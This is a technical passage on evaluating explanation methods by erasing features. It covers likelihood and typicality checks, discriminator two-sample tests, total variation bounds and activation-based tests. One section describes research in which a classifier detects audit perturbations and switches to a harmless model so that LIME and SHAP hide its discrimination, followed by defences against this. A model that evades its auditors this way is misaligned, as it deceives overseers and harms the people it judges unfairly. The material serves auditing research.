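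The check works poorly for mask tokens. Left-to-right models normally see no mask tokens in training, so the probability they give one means little. BERT can't score mask tokens either, because it learned to predict the hidden words, not the mask itself. An evaluator can score only the words around the mask, but this leaves out the mask, which is the part of the input most likely to cause the shift.

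### Simple images score as more likely than photographs

For images, researchers usually report bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values. A lower number means a more likely image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow is a normalizing flow, a generative model that maps images to simple noise through reversible steps, so it can calculate an exact density. It averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on held-out CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 on SVHN, a set of pictures of house numbers, which it was not trained on. Each image has 3,072 values, so the log-likelihood of an SVHN image was on average about 3,300 bits higher.

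The same thing happened with two other kinds of generative model, and averaging five flows didn't help. Nalisnick and colleagues trace it largely to variance. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the pixels in the house-number images vary less around those averages. If the log-density peaks near that common centre and decreases with distance from it, images closer to the centre get a higher density. Moving the pixels of both datasets towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both. Images of a single colour were the most likely of all, at 0.589 bits.

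A grey fill does the same thing to part of an image, so likelihood will probably rise as the evaluator greys out larger solid regions. A fully erased image may have a higher likelihood than any photograph.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measured an image's simplicity by how small it became under lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 across a dozen datasets. When they averaged images of random noise over larger and larger squares, the likelihood rose at each step. This affects comparisons between explanation-guided and random removal, because greying out one object simplifies a photograph, while greying out scattered pixels adds fine detail. The image with the greyed-out object may therefore receive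 a higher likelihood than the one with scattered grey pixels, regardless of which the classifier handles worse.

The pattern has a fairly simple explanation. Write P for the distribution of natural inputs, Q for erased inputs and p for the generative model. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a decomposition from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem:

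mean log p over P − mean log p over Q = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P).

The KL terms measure how badly p fits each distribution, and the entropy H measures how varied the inputs are. If p fits natural inputs well, KL(P‖p) is small. KL(Q‖p) is large when erased inputs are unlike the training data, which should make natural inputs score higher. But a constant fill makes the erased pixels identical in every image, which lowers H(Q) and can make erased inputs score higher despite the poor fit.

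Kim and Yoon also added faint random noise to the house numbers. The flow had rated them as too likely, but with the noise it separated them almost perfectly from the photographs. Adding such noise to a grey fill might reverse the result of the check in the same way, even if the classifier's output barely changed. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that input complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods from diffusion models, which are newer generators.

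### A perfect density would have the same problem

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a better generative model won't make likelihood a reliable test for anomalies, because a density depends on the units in which we record the data.

Suppose a feature x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.6 at x = 0.3, so 0.3 looks more unusual. If the feature is recorded as x³ instead, the density in the new units is 2x divided by the derivative of x³, 3x², which gives 2/(3x). The density is now 0.74 at x = 0.9 and 2.22 at x = 0.3, so 0.9 looks more unusual, even though both densities correctly describe the same data.

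Le Lan and Dinh prove that a reversible change of representation can give points almost any pattern of densities. They also construct changes that keep the overall distribution the same but swap the densities of an ordinary point and an unusual one.

The classifier takes its images in one particular encoding, which settles the units for density, but we have no reason to expect density in those units to track which inputs the classifier mishandles. Text partly avoids the problem because probabilities of discrete sequences don't depend on a choice of units, though they still depend on other arbitrary choices, such as the tokenizer.

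### Likelihood ratios

Dividing one density by another cancels the units. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) used such a ratio to recognise DNA sequences from bacteria that were missing from the training data. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.626. AUROC is the chance that a random foreign input gets a more foreign score than a random natural one, so 0.5 is guessing. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of G and C bases in a sequence, a crude statistic that does little to identify the bacterium.

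Their remedy is a second, background model, trained on the same sequences after randomly replacing some of the characters (10 to 20% usually worked well). The score is

log p(x) − log p_background(x).

In the likelihood ratio between the two models, whatever both capture equally well cancels out. The method requires a guess about what out-of-distribution inputs look like, but the evaluator made the erased inputs and can train the background model on them. A classifier can also estimate such a ratio without computing either density, which is the idea behind the discriminator check.

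Serrà and colleagues use the compressor as the background model. Their score is S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x), where L(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. A higher S means the input is more unlike the training data. As an invented example, suppose a photograph takes 3.4 bits per dimension under the generative model and 4.4 under the compressor, so S is −1.0. Greying out half of it might reduce these to 2.0 and 2.2. Judged by likelihood alone, the greyed image would seem more natural than the original, but S rises to −0.2, correctly indicating that it is less like the training data.

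Their results with Glow trained on CIFAR-10 show where the correction helps:

| Foreign images | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 (similar photographs) | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| TinyImageNet (similar photographs) | 0.663 | 0.716 |

The gains are much smaller when the foreign images resemble the training data. With another generative model, PixelCNN++, the correction even lowered the TinyImageNet figure from 0.642 to 0.589. Covering one small patch of a photograph with grey leaves most of the image unchanged, so I expect the correction to help less there than the first two rows suggest.

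### Typicality tests

Typicality tests reject inputs for being too likely as well as too unlikely. In high dimensions, the most likely point can be one that sampling almost never produces. For a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the log-density at the mean is about 1,536 higher than at a typical sample, yet nearly all samples fall about 55 units from the mean.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) turn this into a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. Their test statistic is the absolute difference between the average negative log-likelihood of a batch of new inputs and the average over the training data. To set the threshold, they draw many batches of the same size from held-out data and measure how large the difference gets by chance.

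The test can detect smaller shifts in a batch of reviews than in a single review. Suppose held-out reviews have a standard deviation of 0.4 in per-token log-likelihood and erasure shifts the mean by 0.2. That is half a standard deviation for one review, which is within ordinary variation, but five standard errors for the mean of 100 reviews. However, the result then applies to the batch rather than to any single review, and a large enough batch will reveal a shift too small to matter.

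The test can also miss erased inputs when two effects cancel. A grey patch's flatness raises an image's likelihood and its abrupt edges lower it, so at some patch sizes the overall likelihood could look typical. Nalisnick and colleagues report success on several of the hard cases from their earlier work, but they also report that results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

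Later work hasn't settled the matter. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that, with layer-by-layer scoring, partly trained flows mostly did better than fully trained ones, so a better fit to the training data doesn't guarantee better detection. Kim and Yoon note that existing likelihood scores often do worse either when the foreign data are simpler than the training data or when they are more complex. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) still describes the paradox as a motivating problem, and criticizes ratios, typicality tests and complexity corrections for reducing the generative model's output to one or a few numbers.

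Kim and Yoon's own fix is to compare each input with stored training images, using features from a separate pretrained network, and add more noise to the input the less similar it is. The flow then scores the noisy input. This put the likelihoods in the expected order on ten pairs of datasets, but it worked about equally well when the flow received only the noise and none of the image. The detection therefore seems to come from the comparison with stored images, which an evaluator might as well use directly.

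### Likely words in place of deleted ones

In text, researchers concerned about likelihood have mostly changed what replaces the erased words instead of measuring how likely the erased input is. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a sentiment classifier that labels any ungrammatical sentence negative. Deleting almost any word from "It's a masterpiece" would then cause a large drop in score, while deleting words from a negative review would cause none, whatever those words meant.

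Their method, OLM, fills the gap with words that a language model proposes, and a word's relevance is its information component under that conditional reference. They compared it with deletion and with the unknown-word token on three tasks, using RoBERTa classifiers, and averaged the correlation between relevance scores over sentences:

| Task | OLM and deletion | OLM and unknown-word token |
|---|---|---|
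| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The correlations show that likelier replacements change the explanation considerably, but Harbecke and Alt compared only relevance scores and didn't report how likely the erased sentences were, so we can't conclude that unlikely text is the reason. On the grammar task, deletion can make a correct sentence incorrect, so a large score drop there may mean that the classifier is judging grammar correctly.

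One of Harbecke and Alt's examples suggests another reason for the differences. In the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", "forced" gets high relevance only when it is replaced with sampled words. These included "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful", all of which moved the classifier's prediction almost entirely to positive. Deleting "forced" adds no praise, so part of the gap between the two methods comes from what the replacements add. They also warn that a language model may propose words that are grammatical but make no sense for the task.

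### Weighting graphs by likelihood

A gentler option is to keep the unnatural inputs but give them less weight. *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu et al., NeurIPS 2023) does this for models that classify graphs, for example labeling molecules as mutagenic or harmless. An explanation here is a part of the graph. The paper's metric, OAR, keeps that part fixed, randomly adds and deletes edges in the rest, and takes a weighted average of the model's predictions. If the average stays close to the original prediction, the explanation probably contains what the model needs.

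The weights come from an autoencoder trained on the original graphs. It compresses each altered graph to a short code and reconstructs the edges from that code. The reconstruction loss is the negative log-probability of the real edges given the code, which roughly measures how unlikely the graph is. Each graph's weight is inversely proportional to its loss. Suppose three altered graphs have losses of 10, 12 and 40 and predictions of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.20. The plain mean of the predictions is 0.62. The weights are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12, so the weighted mean is 0.75.

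They tested whether OAR ranks six explainers in the same order as recall, the share of known relevant edges that an explainer finds. Averaged over four datasets, OAR ordered 97% of pairs of explainers the same way as recall, while ordinary removal did so for 62%. The paper reports these figures as Kendall correlations, but they match the share of pairs in the same order, for which guessing gives 50%. A simplified version, SimOAR, drops the autoencoder, gives every altered graph equal weight and allows only a small number of changes. It ordered 88% of pairs the same way as recall.

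So most of the improvement came without any likelihood estimate. Fang and colleagues noticed that this was because the autoencoder's weights roughly tracked the number of edges they had changed, which they already knew. They recommend SimOAR partly because training the autoencoder took 93.7% of the running time on their largest dataset, and partly because using it requires trusting a second opaque model. Their measure of improvement also favors explanations that match how the data were built or what chemists know, though the model may have used something else.

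### Distance in a network's features

In *POMELO*, a version of LIME that alters images with generative models, Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026) measure what they call distribution alignment using a classifier's activations instead of pixel likelihood. They pass altered portraits through a ResNet-18 trained on the same collection and take the activations just before its output. They then compute a Mahalanobis score, the distance to the nearest class's cluster of training images, scaled by the cluster's spread.

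| Images | Score (lower is closer) |
|---|---|
| Altered by a normalizing flow | 398 |
| Held-out portraits, unaltered | 413 |
| Altered by a diffusion model | 415 |
| Inpainted segments | 418 |
| Segments in their own average colour | 423 |
| Blurred segments | 496 |
| Grey segments | 611 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 640 |
| Black segments | 717 |
| Random noise | 1,388 |

By this measure, grey segments are nearly as far from the portraits as photographs of frogs and lorries are. That result is sensible, and pixel likelihood may well give the opposite. The measure is more similar to tests on the evaluated model's own activations than to a likelihood check.

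A good score can mean that little was erased. Portraits with average-colour segments score almost as well as real ones, probably for this reason. The classifier's task was to recognise hair colour, and each 64 × 64 portrait had about 65 segments, so a segment painted in its own average colour keeps most of the evidence about hair. Ademi and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, in which returning the original image gives perfect alignment. The flow and diffusion methods also change the whole portrait, so their scores don't apply to methods that erase only chosen features.

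Black segments pushed the predictions towards black hair. The score of 717 indicates that these segments are unusual, but the evaluator has to look at the predicted classes to find out what effect they had.

### The evaluated model is missing from the calculation

The two classifiers introduced at the start agree on natural sentences, but the masked film review had a shift component of 0.30 for one and −0.10 for the other. The review's likelihood is the same in both cases because its calculation doesn't involve the classifier, so no threshold or correction can turn it into two different shift components.

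For example, one of Blücher and colleagues' two ResNet-50s coped well with grey patches and the other didn't. An improbable input can be harmless, like a review that names an obscure director. A general language model also gives high likelihood to a fluent paragraph about tax law, which a classifier trained only on film reviews can't be expected to handle sensibly.

The check is still useful for comparing replacement schemes before a test. The evaluator erases the same features under each scheme, confirms that the fills don't restore the erased content, and prefers the scheme whose inputs have likelihoods least far above or below the held-out range. For images, this comparison needs a likelihood score corrected for image simplicity. The check is also a quick way to find serious bugs. If the erased texts have higher perplexities than nearly every held-out text, the cause may be a bug, such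 as the tokenizer splitting a mask string into brackets and letters, and the evaluator should read a few of the erased texts before interpreting any score drop.

A correlation between likelihood and score drop across many erasures does not show that distribution shift caused the drops, even if the least likely inputs have the largest ones. A word like "superb" is both strong evidence and hard to predict, so erasing it changes the likelihood and the information at once. Trying several fills in the same gap keeps the lost word constant, but fills such as "wooden" and "great" differ in meaning as well as likelihood.

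## Training a discriminator to detect erased inputs

A classifier can learn to tell natural inputs from erased ones without computing the likelihood of either. It only has to find a difference between the two groups, so it can easily detect a flat grey patch, even one that raises an image's likelihood. Statisticians call this procedure a classifier two-sample test. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes its standard form and traces the idea to a 2003 paper by Friedman.

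### Running the test

Adapted to erasure, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect natural inputs that were not in the evaluated model's training data, and make an erased copy of each with the explainer, erased share and replacement scheme under study.
2. Label the natural inputs 0 and the erased ones 1, then divide them into a training set and a test set, keeping each input and its erased copy in the same set.
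3. Train the discriminator on the training set, and use only that set to choose its settings.
4. Measure its accuracy on a test set that is half natural and half erased.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

The split matters because an input and its erased copy are nearly identical. A discriminator trained on a natural review may label the erased copy natural because it closely matches the training example. This leakage lowers accuracy, sometimes below 50%, and can hide a real difference. Keeping only one version of each review in the test set is simplest, because the formulas below assume independent test inputs. In a dry run on natural inputs with random labels, accuracy should be near 50%. If it isn't, there is probably a bug.

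If the two groups had the same distribution, each test prediction would have a 50% chance of being correct, and the accuracy on n inputs would have a standard error of √(0.25/n). With 1,000 test inputs, that is 1.6 percentage points. An accuracy of 54% is about 2.5 standard errors above chance, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.006, and an accuracy of 95% is about 28 standard errors above.

Both results reject the hypothesis that the groups are the same, but the size of the difference is more useful to know. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, point out that two samples almost never come from exactly the same distribution, so a flexible enough classifier with enough data will always find a difference.

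Small test sets, by contrast, can miss a real difference. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a discriminator with a true accuracy of 54% has an 81% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level on 1,000 inputs. At a true accuracy of 52%, the chance is only 35%, and raising it to 80% would take about 3,900 inputs. A larger test set also leaves fewer inputs for training. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists this as a drawback of the method, and adds that the statistic is coarse because it counts correct answers but ignores how confident they were. The standard error above also leaves out the variation in accuracy between training runs, so it is worth training the discriminator several times.

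### From accuracy to a bound on the score drop

Accuracy converts into a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The total variation distance between natural inputs P and erased inputs Q is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of inputs A:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Suppose a discriminator labels the inputs in some set A natural and all others erased. On balanced data its accuracy is

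½P(A) + ½[1 − Q(A)] = ½ + ½[P(A) − Q(A)].

Twice the accuracy, minus one, therefore equals P(A) − Q(A), which can't exceed TV. The best possible discriminator uses the set A that maximizes this difference, so it reaches TV exactly. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove both facts in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* for a different problem, comparing versions of self-driving software that encountered different traffic.

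A discriminator accuracy of 54% gives an estimated lower bound of 0.08 on TV distance, and 95% accuracy gives 0.90. Allowing for sampling error at the one-sided 95% level lowers these bounds to about 0.03 and 0.88. According to *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024), the estimate falls below the true distance by twice the difference between the discriminator's error and the lowest possible error. If the best possible accuracy were 70%, the true distance would be 0.40, and a discriminator with 54% accuracy would underestimate it by 0.32.

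Total variation matters for erasure because it limits how much an average score can change. Let f(x) be any score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a review is positive. The mean of f is the area under the curve of P(f > t) as t runs from 0 to 1, so

mean of f over P − mean of f over Q = ∫₀¹ [P(f > t) − Q(f > t)] dt ≤ TV(P, Q).

The inequality holds because each bracket is a difference in probability for a single set of inputs. If the true TV were 0.08, erasure could lower any model's average probability of "positive" by at most 0.08.

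A discriminator's failure to detect erased inputs doesn't guarantee that the score drop is small. Accuracy near 54% shows only that the TV distance is at least about 0.08. The drop can't exceed the TV distance, but that distance could be much larger than 0.08. A larger discriminator, or one trained on more data, might reach 90% on the same inputs.

A large drop in the average score does imply that erased inputs are detectable. If erasure lowers the average probability of "positive" by 0.50, then TV is at least 0.50 and some discriminator must reach 75% accuracy. One such discriminator applies a threshold to the evaluated model's own score. This holds whether the drop came from lost information or distribution shift, so training a second network to confirm that the inputs are detectable adds almost nothing.

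### Three limits of the bound

The score f must depend only on the input, but comprehensiveness also depends on which class the model predicted for the original review. Suppose a replacement scheme swapped each review for a random one from the same balanced collection. No discriminator could beat chance, because the replacements would be ordinary reviews in the usual proportions. Yet the probability of the originally predicted class would fall sharply for about half of them. Running the test separately for each predicted class would reveal the problem, because negative reviews would appear among the replacements for positive ones.

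The bound also limits only the average drop, not the drop on any single input. With a TV of 0.08, the score could drop by 1.0 on 8% of inputs and stay the same on the rest. Michel and Näf give an example of how accuracy can miss such a minority. They drew 10,000 points from each of two distributions that were the same except that 1% of the second came from a separate cluster. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) with the usual cutoff of 0.5 was right 49.9% of the time, for a p-value of 0.65. With a cutoff of 0.7, it flagged 75 points from the second sample and 13 from the first, and the p-value fell to 0.0009. An inpainting method that fails badly on one photograph in a hundred could produce the same pattern. Looking at the inputs with the most extreme discriminator outputs helps, but picking the cutoff after seeing the results requires a correction like the one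 Michel and Näf derive.

Finally, natural inputs may be the wrong comparison. If an explainer picks out emotive words and the evaluator deletes them, a discriminator can succeed just by noticing that the reviews contain little praise. In that case it has detected the missing evidence, which is what the erasure was supposed to remove. A better comparison for this purpose is between erased inputs and copies of the same inputs with natural fills in the gaps. Both groups lack the original words, and the mean score over the fills is the reference R. Applying the inequality to these two groups gives

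|mean of (R − f(x̃))| ≤ TV(filled, erased),

which limits the average shift component instead of the whole drop. A trained discriminator still supplies only a lower bound on the right-hand side.

### Detectable inputs that do no harm, and the reverse

Detecting mask tokens requires no training. A one-line program that searches for the token identifies every masked text, so TV is 1 and the inequality allows any average change in score, including none. Grey squares are nearly as easy to detect, because photographs rarely contain a block of exactly equal pixels.

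Even convincing fills may be easy to detect. Lopez-Paz and Oquab applied their test to pictures from generative adversarial networks, which are image generators trained to fool a discriminator. The test was almost perfectly accurate on raw pixels, whether the pictures looked good or bad, because they all contained faint checkerboard patterns. Inpainted patches may well contain similar traces. If the test is nearly 100% accurate for every replacement scheme, it can't rank the schemes, and it doesn't show that a classifier reacts to the traces.

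Detectability and harm are separate properties, and all four combinations occur. Here "harmful" means that the shift component is large.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Grey patches, given to a network that learned to ignore them | The mask token in the film review |
| Undetectable | Fair natural fills, averaged over many draws | A single fluent fill that adds new evidence |

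In the film review, the mask token and the fill "wooden" both give a score of 0.40, so both have a shift component of 0.30. A discriminator flags the mask token every time, but there is no reason to flag an ordinary sentence like "The acting is wooden and the plot moves quickly". The error cancels over many draws if the fills are fair, but not if the generator favors negative words. The only sign of that bias is a slight excess of negative words across many texts, each of which looks natural.

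Detection is therefore weak evidence about the cause of a drop, and with mask tokens its likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

Detectability has been more useful for comparing replacement schemes. Rong and colleagues worried that the shape of the erased region might itself reveal the class. They proposed estimating each missing pixel from its neighbours by solving a system of linear equations, then adding a little random noise so that a model can't learn the linear relationship. A network they trained to locate the filled-in pixels did significantly worse after this treatment than after filling with a fixed value. That is a good reason to prefer the scheme if leakage through the mask is the concern, but it doesn't show whether the scheme disturbs a given classifier less.

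### A model built to exploit detectability

Under the inequality, a model's average score can differ between natural and erased inputs by as much as TV, and some model always reaches that limit. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that exploit this. They imagine a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier and knows an auditor will examine it with LIME or SHAP. Both methods alter an input many times and fit a simple linear model to the classifier's responses. The version of LIME they tested adds random noise to every feature. SHAP estimates Shapley values by replacing random subsets of features with typical values from the data, so it is closer to erasure.

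The company's program has three parts: a biased classifier f that decides purely on a sensitive attribute such as race, an innocuous classifier ψ that uses some harmless feature, and a random forest trained to distinguish original inputs from altered copies of them. The program returns f(x) if the input looks natural and ψ(x) if it looks altered. Real applicants therefore get the biased decision, while the explainer mostly sees the harmless one because it mostly queries the program with altered inputs.

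Slack and colleagues tested this on records of criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset), crime statistics for US communities, and German credit applications. The table shows the share of held-out cases in which the attack that used one harmless feature moved the top attribution away from the sensitive attribute.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% |
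| German Credit | 91% | 85% |

When ψ combined two harmless features, the SHAP attack succeeded less often, in 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues say this is because SHAP's attributions must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread credit over several features when no single one stands out.

Against SHAP, the program also sometimes disagreed with f on real inputs. Agreement was 91% on COMPAS, 80% on German Credit and 75% on Communities and Crime, presumably because the detector mistook some real inputs for altered ones. Against LIME, the program always agreed with f on real inputs. A company hiding its discrimination from SHAP this way would have to give up a good part of it.

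They also varied the quality of the detector on COMPAS, measured by F1, which combines the share of altered inputs it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. With poor detectors, both explainers still ranked race first. LIME continued to do so until the detector was fairly accurate, then stopped abruptly, and rarely ranked race first above an F1 of 0.8. SHAP began to rank race first less often at an F1 of about 0.45, but the decline was gradual, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely. These thresholds can't be converted into total variation. On balanced data, a useless detector that calls everything altered has an F1 of 0.67, while one with an F1 of 0.45 may be catching a third of the altered inputs with few false alarms.

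Hsia and colleagues' wrapper inflated comprehensiveness with the same trick. Slack and colleagues also show that the trick can hide a feature that a model relies on completely, and that it works better as altered inputs become easier to detect. Detectability therefore makes it possible for a model to behave differently on natural and altered inputs, but this doesn't show that ordinary models do so. The researchers built the switch deliberately, whereas ordinary training normally includes no altered inputs and so doesn't reward a classifier for treating them differently.

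Even programs deliberately built to switch their behavior on altered inputs did so only for a particular kind of alteration. Those built to fool LIME had no effect on SHAP, although SHAP's inputs are also artificial.

### Defences against the attack

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes two defences that make the altered inputs harder to detect. One is a version of SHAP that draws replacements from similar cases. The other is an explainer called EMaP that moves inputs along directions chosen to preserve the shape of the data. Both helped against the attack, as expected from the inequality, because a program has to recognise altered inputs to switch its behaviour on them.

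Carmichael and Scheirer's own defence leaves the explainer alone and looks for suspicious answers. The auditor first collects the model's decisions on a set of real inputs. For each altered input, the auditor finds its nearest neighbours in that set and measures the typical distance to neighbours with the same decision (d_same) and to neighbours with another decision (d_other). The score is

d_other / (d_other + d_same).

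A low score means the model treated the altered input differently from the real cases around it. If altered inputs score much lower than real ones overall, the auditor suspects an attack. To repair an explanation, the auditor discards the low-scoring inputs and generates new ones until there are enough.

The defence worked on the same three datasets. For LIME on COMPAS with two harmless features, the attack had cut the rank correlation between the explanation and the features the model actually used from 0.31 to 0.10, and the defence restored it to 0.31. The results for detecting the attack are less certain. A single threshold separated attacked from honest models without error, but for LIME it had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12 on a scale where attacked models scored from 0.12 to 0.30. That range came from the same experiments, so it may not hold on new data.

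Their replication also reports the detector's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on real and altered inputs), which F1 obscures. It was 99% for LIME on every dataset. For SHAP it was 82% on COMPAS, 71% on German Credit and 85% on Communities and Crime, so TV is at least about 0.64, 0.42 and 0.70 respectively. The switch evidently works without near-perfect detection, since Slack and colleagues displaced the sensitive attribute in 85% of cases on German Credit, where the detector was weakest.

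I would be wary of using the nearest-neighbour score to filter erased inputs, even though, unlike the discriminator, it takes account of the evaluated model's answers. When an evaluator masks "superb" and the model changes its answer because it has lost its main evidence, the nearest real reviews are still positive ones that contain "superb". The new answer therefore looks anomalous, and the filter would remove some of the most informative erasures along with the misleading ones.

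In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced the COMPAS results and tried a simpler method, multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. They hoped to combine LIME's resistance to weak detectors with SHAP's slower decline against strong ones. The product identified race reliably until the detector's F1 reached about 0.75, after which its reliability declined gradually.

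However, they tested the product only against detectors designed for LIME or for SHAP, and they acknowledge that a fair test needs a detector designed for the combination. This gap is serious because a program built to fool LIME leaves SHAP intact, so in some of these tests half of the product was still sound. A detector trained on both kinds of altered input might defeat both at once.

### Testing the model's representations

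A discriminator becomes more informative when it works from what the evaluated model does with an input. Let h(x) be the activations at some layer of that model. The score depends on the input only through h(x), and Michel and Näf note that passing data through a function can't increase total variation. So

|average change in score| ≤ TV at layer h ≤ TV of the inputs.

Suppose a discriminator can always recognise masked reviews from their text, but no discriminator could exceed 60% accuracy from the last layer's activations. TV at that layer is then 0.20, so the average scores of masked and unmasked reviews can differ by at most 0.20. The model has discarded most of what made the masked reviews recognisable. In practice the evaluator has only a trained discriminator, whose accuracy gives a lower bound on TV, but following that accuracy from layer to layer gives some idea of where the difference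 fades.

After their pixel-level discriminator tests saturated, Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran the test on features from a ResNet trained on ImageNet, and could then separate good image generators from poor ones. The ResNet was not the model under evaluation, so its features may not match what an evaluated classifier responds to. Using the evaluated model's own activations to diagnose a score drop is an extrapolation from their work, and the discriminator may still separate erased and unerased inputs along a direction that the model's final layer ignores.

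Results for the whole sample are also more robust than results for particular inputs. When Lu and colleagues tried representations of 10, 64 and 128 numbers, overall accuracy stayed between about 54% and 56%, but the regions where the two samples seemed to differ were fragmented at 10 and disappeared at 128.

### Correcting a biased set of fills

A discriminator can also help estimate the reference R. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) points out that a classifier's odds equal the ratio of the two densities times a known constant. The constant is 1 when the training data is balanced. If a well-calibrated discriminator gives an input a probability d of being generated, natural inputs of that kind are (1 − d)/d times as common as generated ones.

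Suppose the five words for the gap in the film review are equally likely in natural text, but a flawed generator proposes "wooden" half the time and each of the other four an eighth of the time. The plain mean of the classifier's scores is then 0.59 instead of 0.70. An ideal discriminator gives "wooden" a 71% probability of being generated and the others 38%, so the weights are 0.4 and 1.6. The weighted mean is

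0.5 × 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.125 × 1.6 × (0.92 + 0.85 + 0.75 + 0.58) = 0.70.

The training gaps should be at random positions for this to recover the conditional reference. If they are selected using an explainer, the natural examples will mostly be words that the explainer scores as important, and the weights will be higher for fills of the same kind.

Lu and colleagues use such weights to estimate how a vehicle would have performed in different traffic. They note that this requires overlap, meaning that anything that occurs in the target distribution must also be able to occur in the sample. If the generator never produces "uneven", reweighting its samples cannot add the word. The method fails entirely for masked text, since no masked review is also a natural one. Lu and colleagues stop looking for local differences once the discriminator's accuracy is much above 60%, which many erasure schemes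 will exceed.

### Matching removals on detectability

An evaluator who matches random removals to the explanation's by the number and arrangement of erased words has to guess which properties matter. A discriminator could identify these properties instead. The evaluator makes many random removals of the same size as the explanation's and keeps those the discriminator detects about as easily. The argument for doing this with erasure is theoretical, and the numbers here are invented.

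In the 24-word review, masking the explainer's four adjacent words lowered the score by 0.36. Nearly all masked texts have a discriminator output d close to 1, so the evaluator compares log-odds, the logarithm of d/(1 − d), which still vary in that range. If the explanation's removal has log-odds of 6, scattered random removals between 2 and 4, and adjacent runs between 5 and 7, then keeping only removals between 5.5 and 6.5 selects adjacent runs, whose mean drop is 0.35. The excess of the explanation's drop over the mean drop of the comparison removals shrinks from 0.24 to 0.01, without the evaluator having to consider adjacency. This works only if the pool includes adjacent runs, and random draws would almost never supply one, because only 21 of the 10,626 ways to choose four words from 24 are adjacent.

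Training the discriminator to separate the explanation's removals from random ones, and then matching on its output, can eliminate the effect under study. If the two groups of erased inputs became truly indistinguishable, the inequality would force their average scores to be equal, and even a perfect explanation would show no excess. The discriminator's input should therefore include the positions and arrangement of the masks, but not the remaining words.

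### Does detectability predict the drop?

An evaluator can also test whether more detectable removals cause larger drops when the number of erased words is fixed. For example, they could erase four random words from each review, repeat this 100 times, and relate the drop to the discriminator's log-odds within each review. If there is no relationship, the features that make these inputs easy to detect probably don't affect the score. A positive relationship is as ambiguous as one between likelihood and the drop, because the removals also differ in how much evidence they remove.

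The evaluator can remove the ambiguity by erasing the same words every time and varying only how the gap looks, for example by replacing each word with one, two or five mask tokens. R is then the same in every version, so any change in the drop comes from the shift component. If the drop grows from 0.12 with one token per word to 0.33 with five, the shift component differs by 0.21 between those versions, so its size must be at least 0.105 in one of them. A constant drop is weaker evidence, since the model may react to the first mask token and ignore the rest.

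## Checking how the evaluated model itself responds to erased inputs

How much distribution shift lowers the score depends on how the evaluated classifier responds to the mask, but an outside detector gives a masked review the same result whichever classifier is being evaluated. The review's unfamiliarity to the evaluated model is therefore a better clue to shift than its unfamiliarity to the detector.

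The evaluator can look for signs of distribution shift in the model's activations, in its confidence, or in disagreement between copies of the model trained with different random seeds. All three are indirect evidence, because a model can process an input unusually and still arrive at a reasonable score.

### Comparing activations with those on held-out inputs

Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, developed a test called MaSF for image classifiers. It compares a network's activations on one input with its activations on held-out inputs, and requires no retraining. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, adapted it to text. The name stands for Max-Simes-Fisher, after the three operations that reduce thousands of activations to one p-value:

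1. Run the model on a set of validation texts. For each unit in each layer, record the unit's highest activation over all the tokens in a text.
2. Do the same for the erased text. For each unit, find the share of validation texts with a higher value and the share with a lower one. The smaller share is the unit's p-value.
3. Combine the p-values within each layer by Simes's method: sort the N values from smallest to largest, multiply the i-th by N/i, and keep the smallest result.
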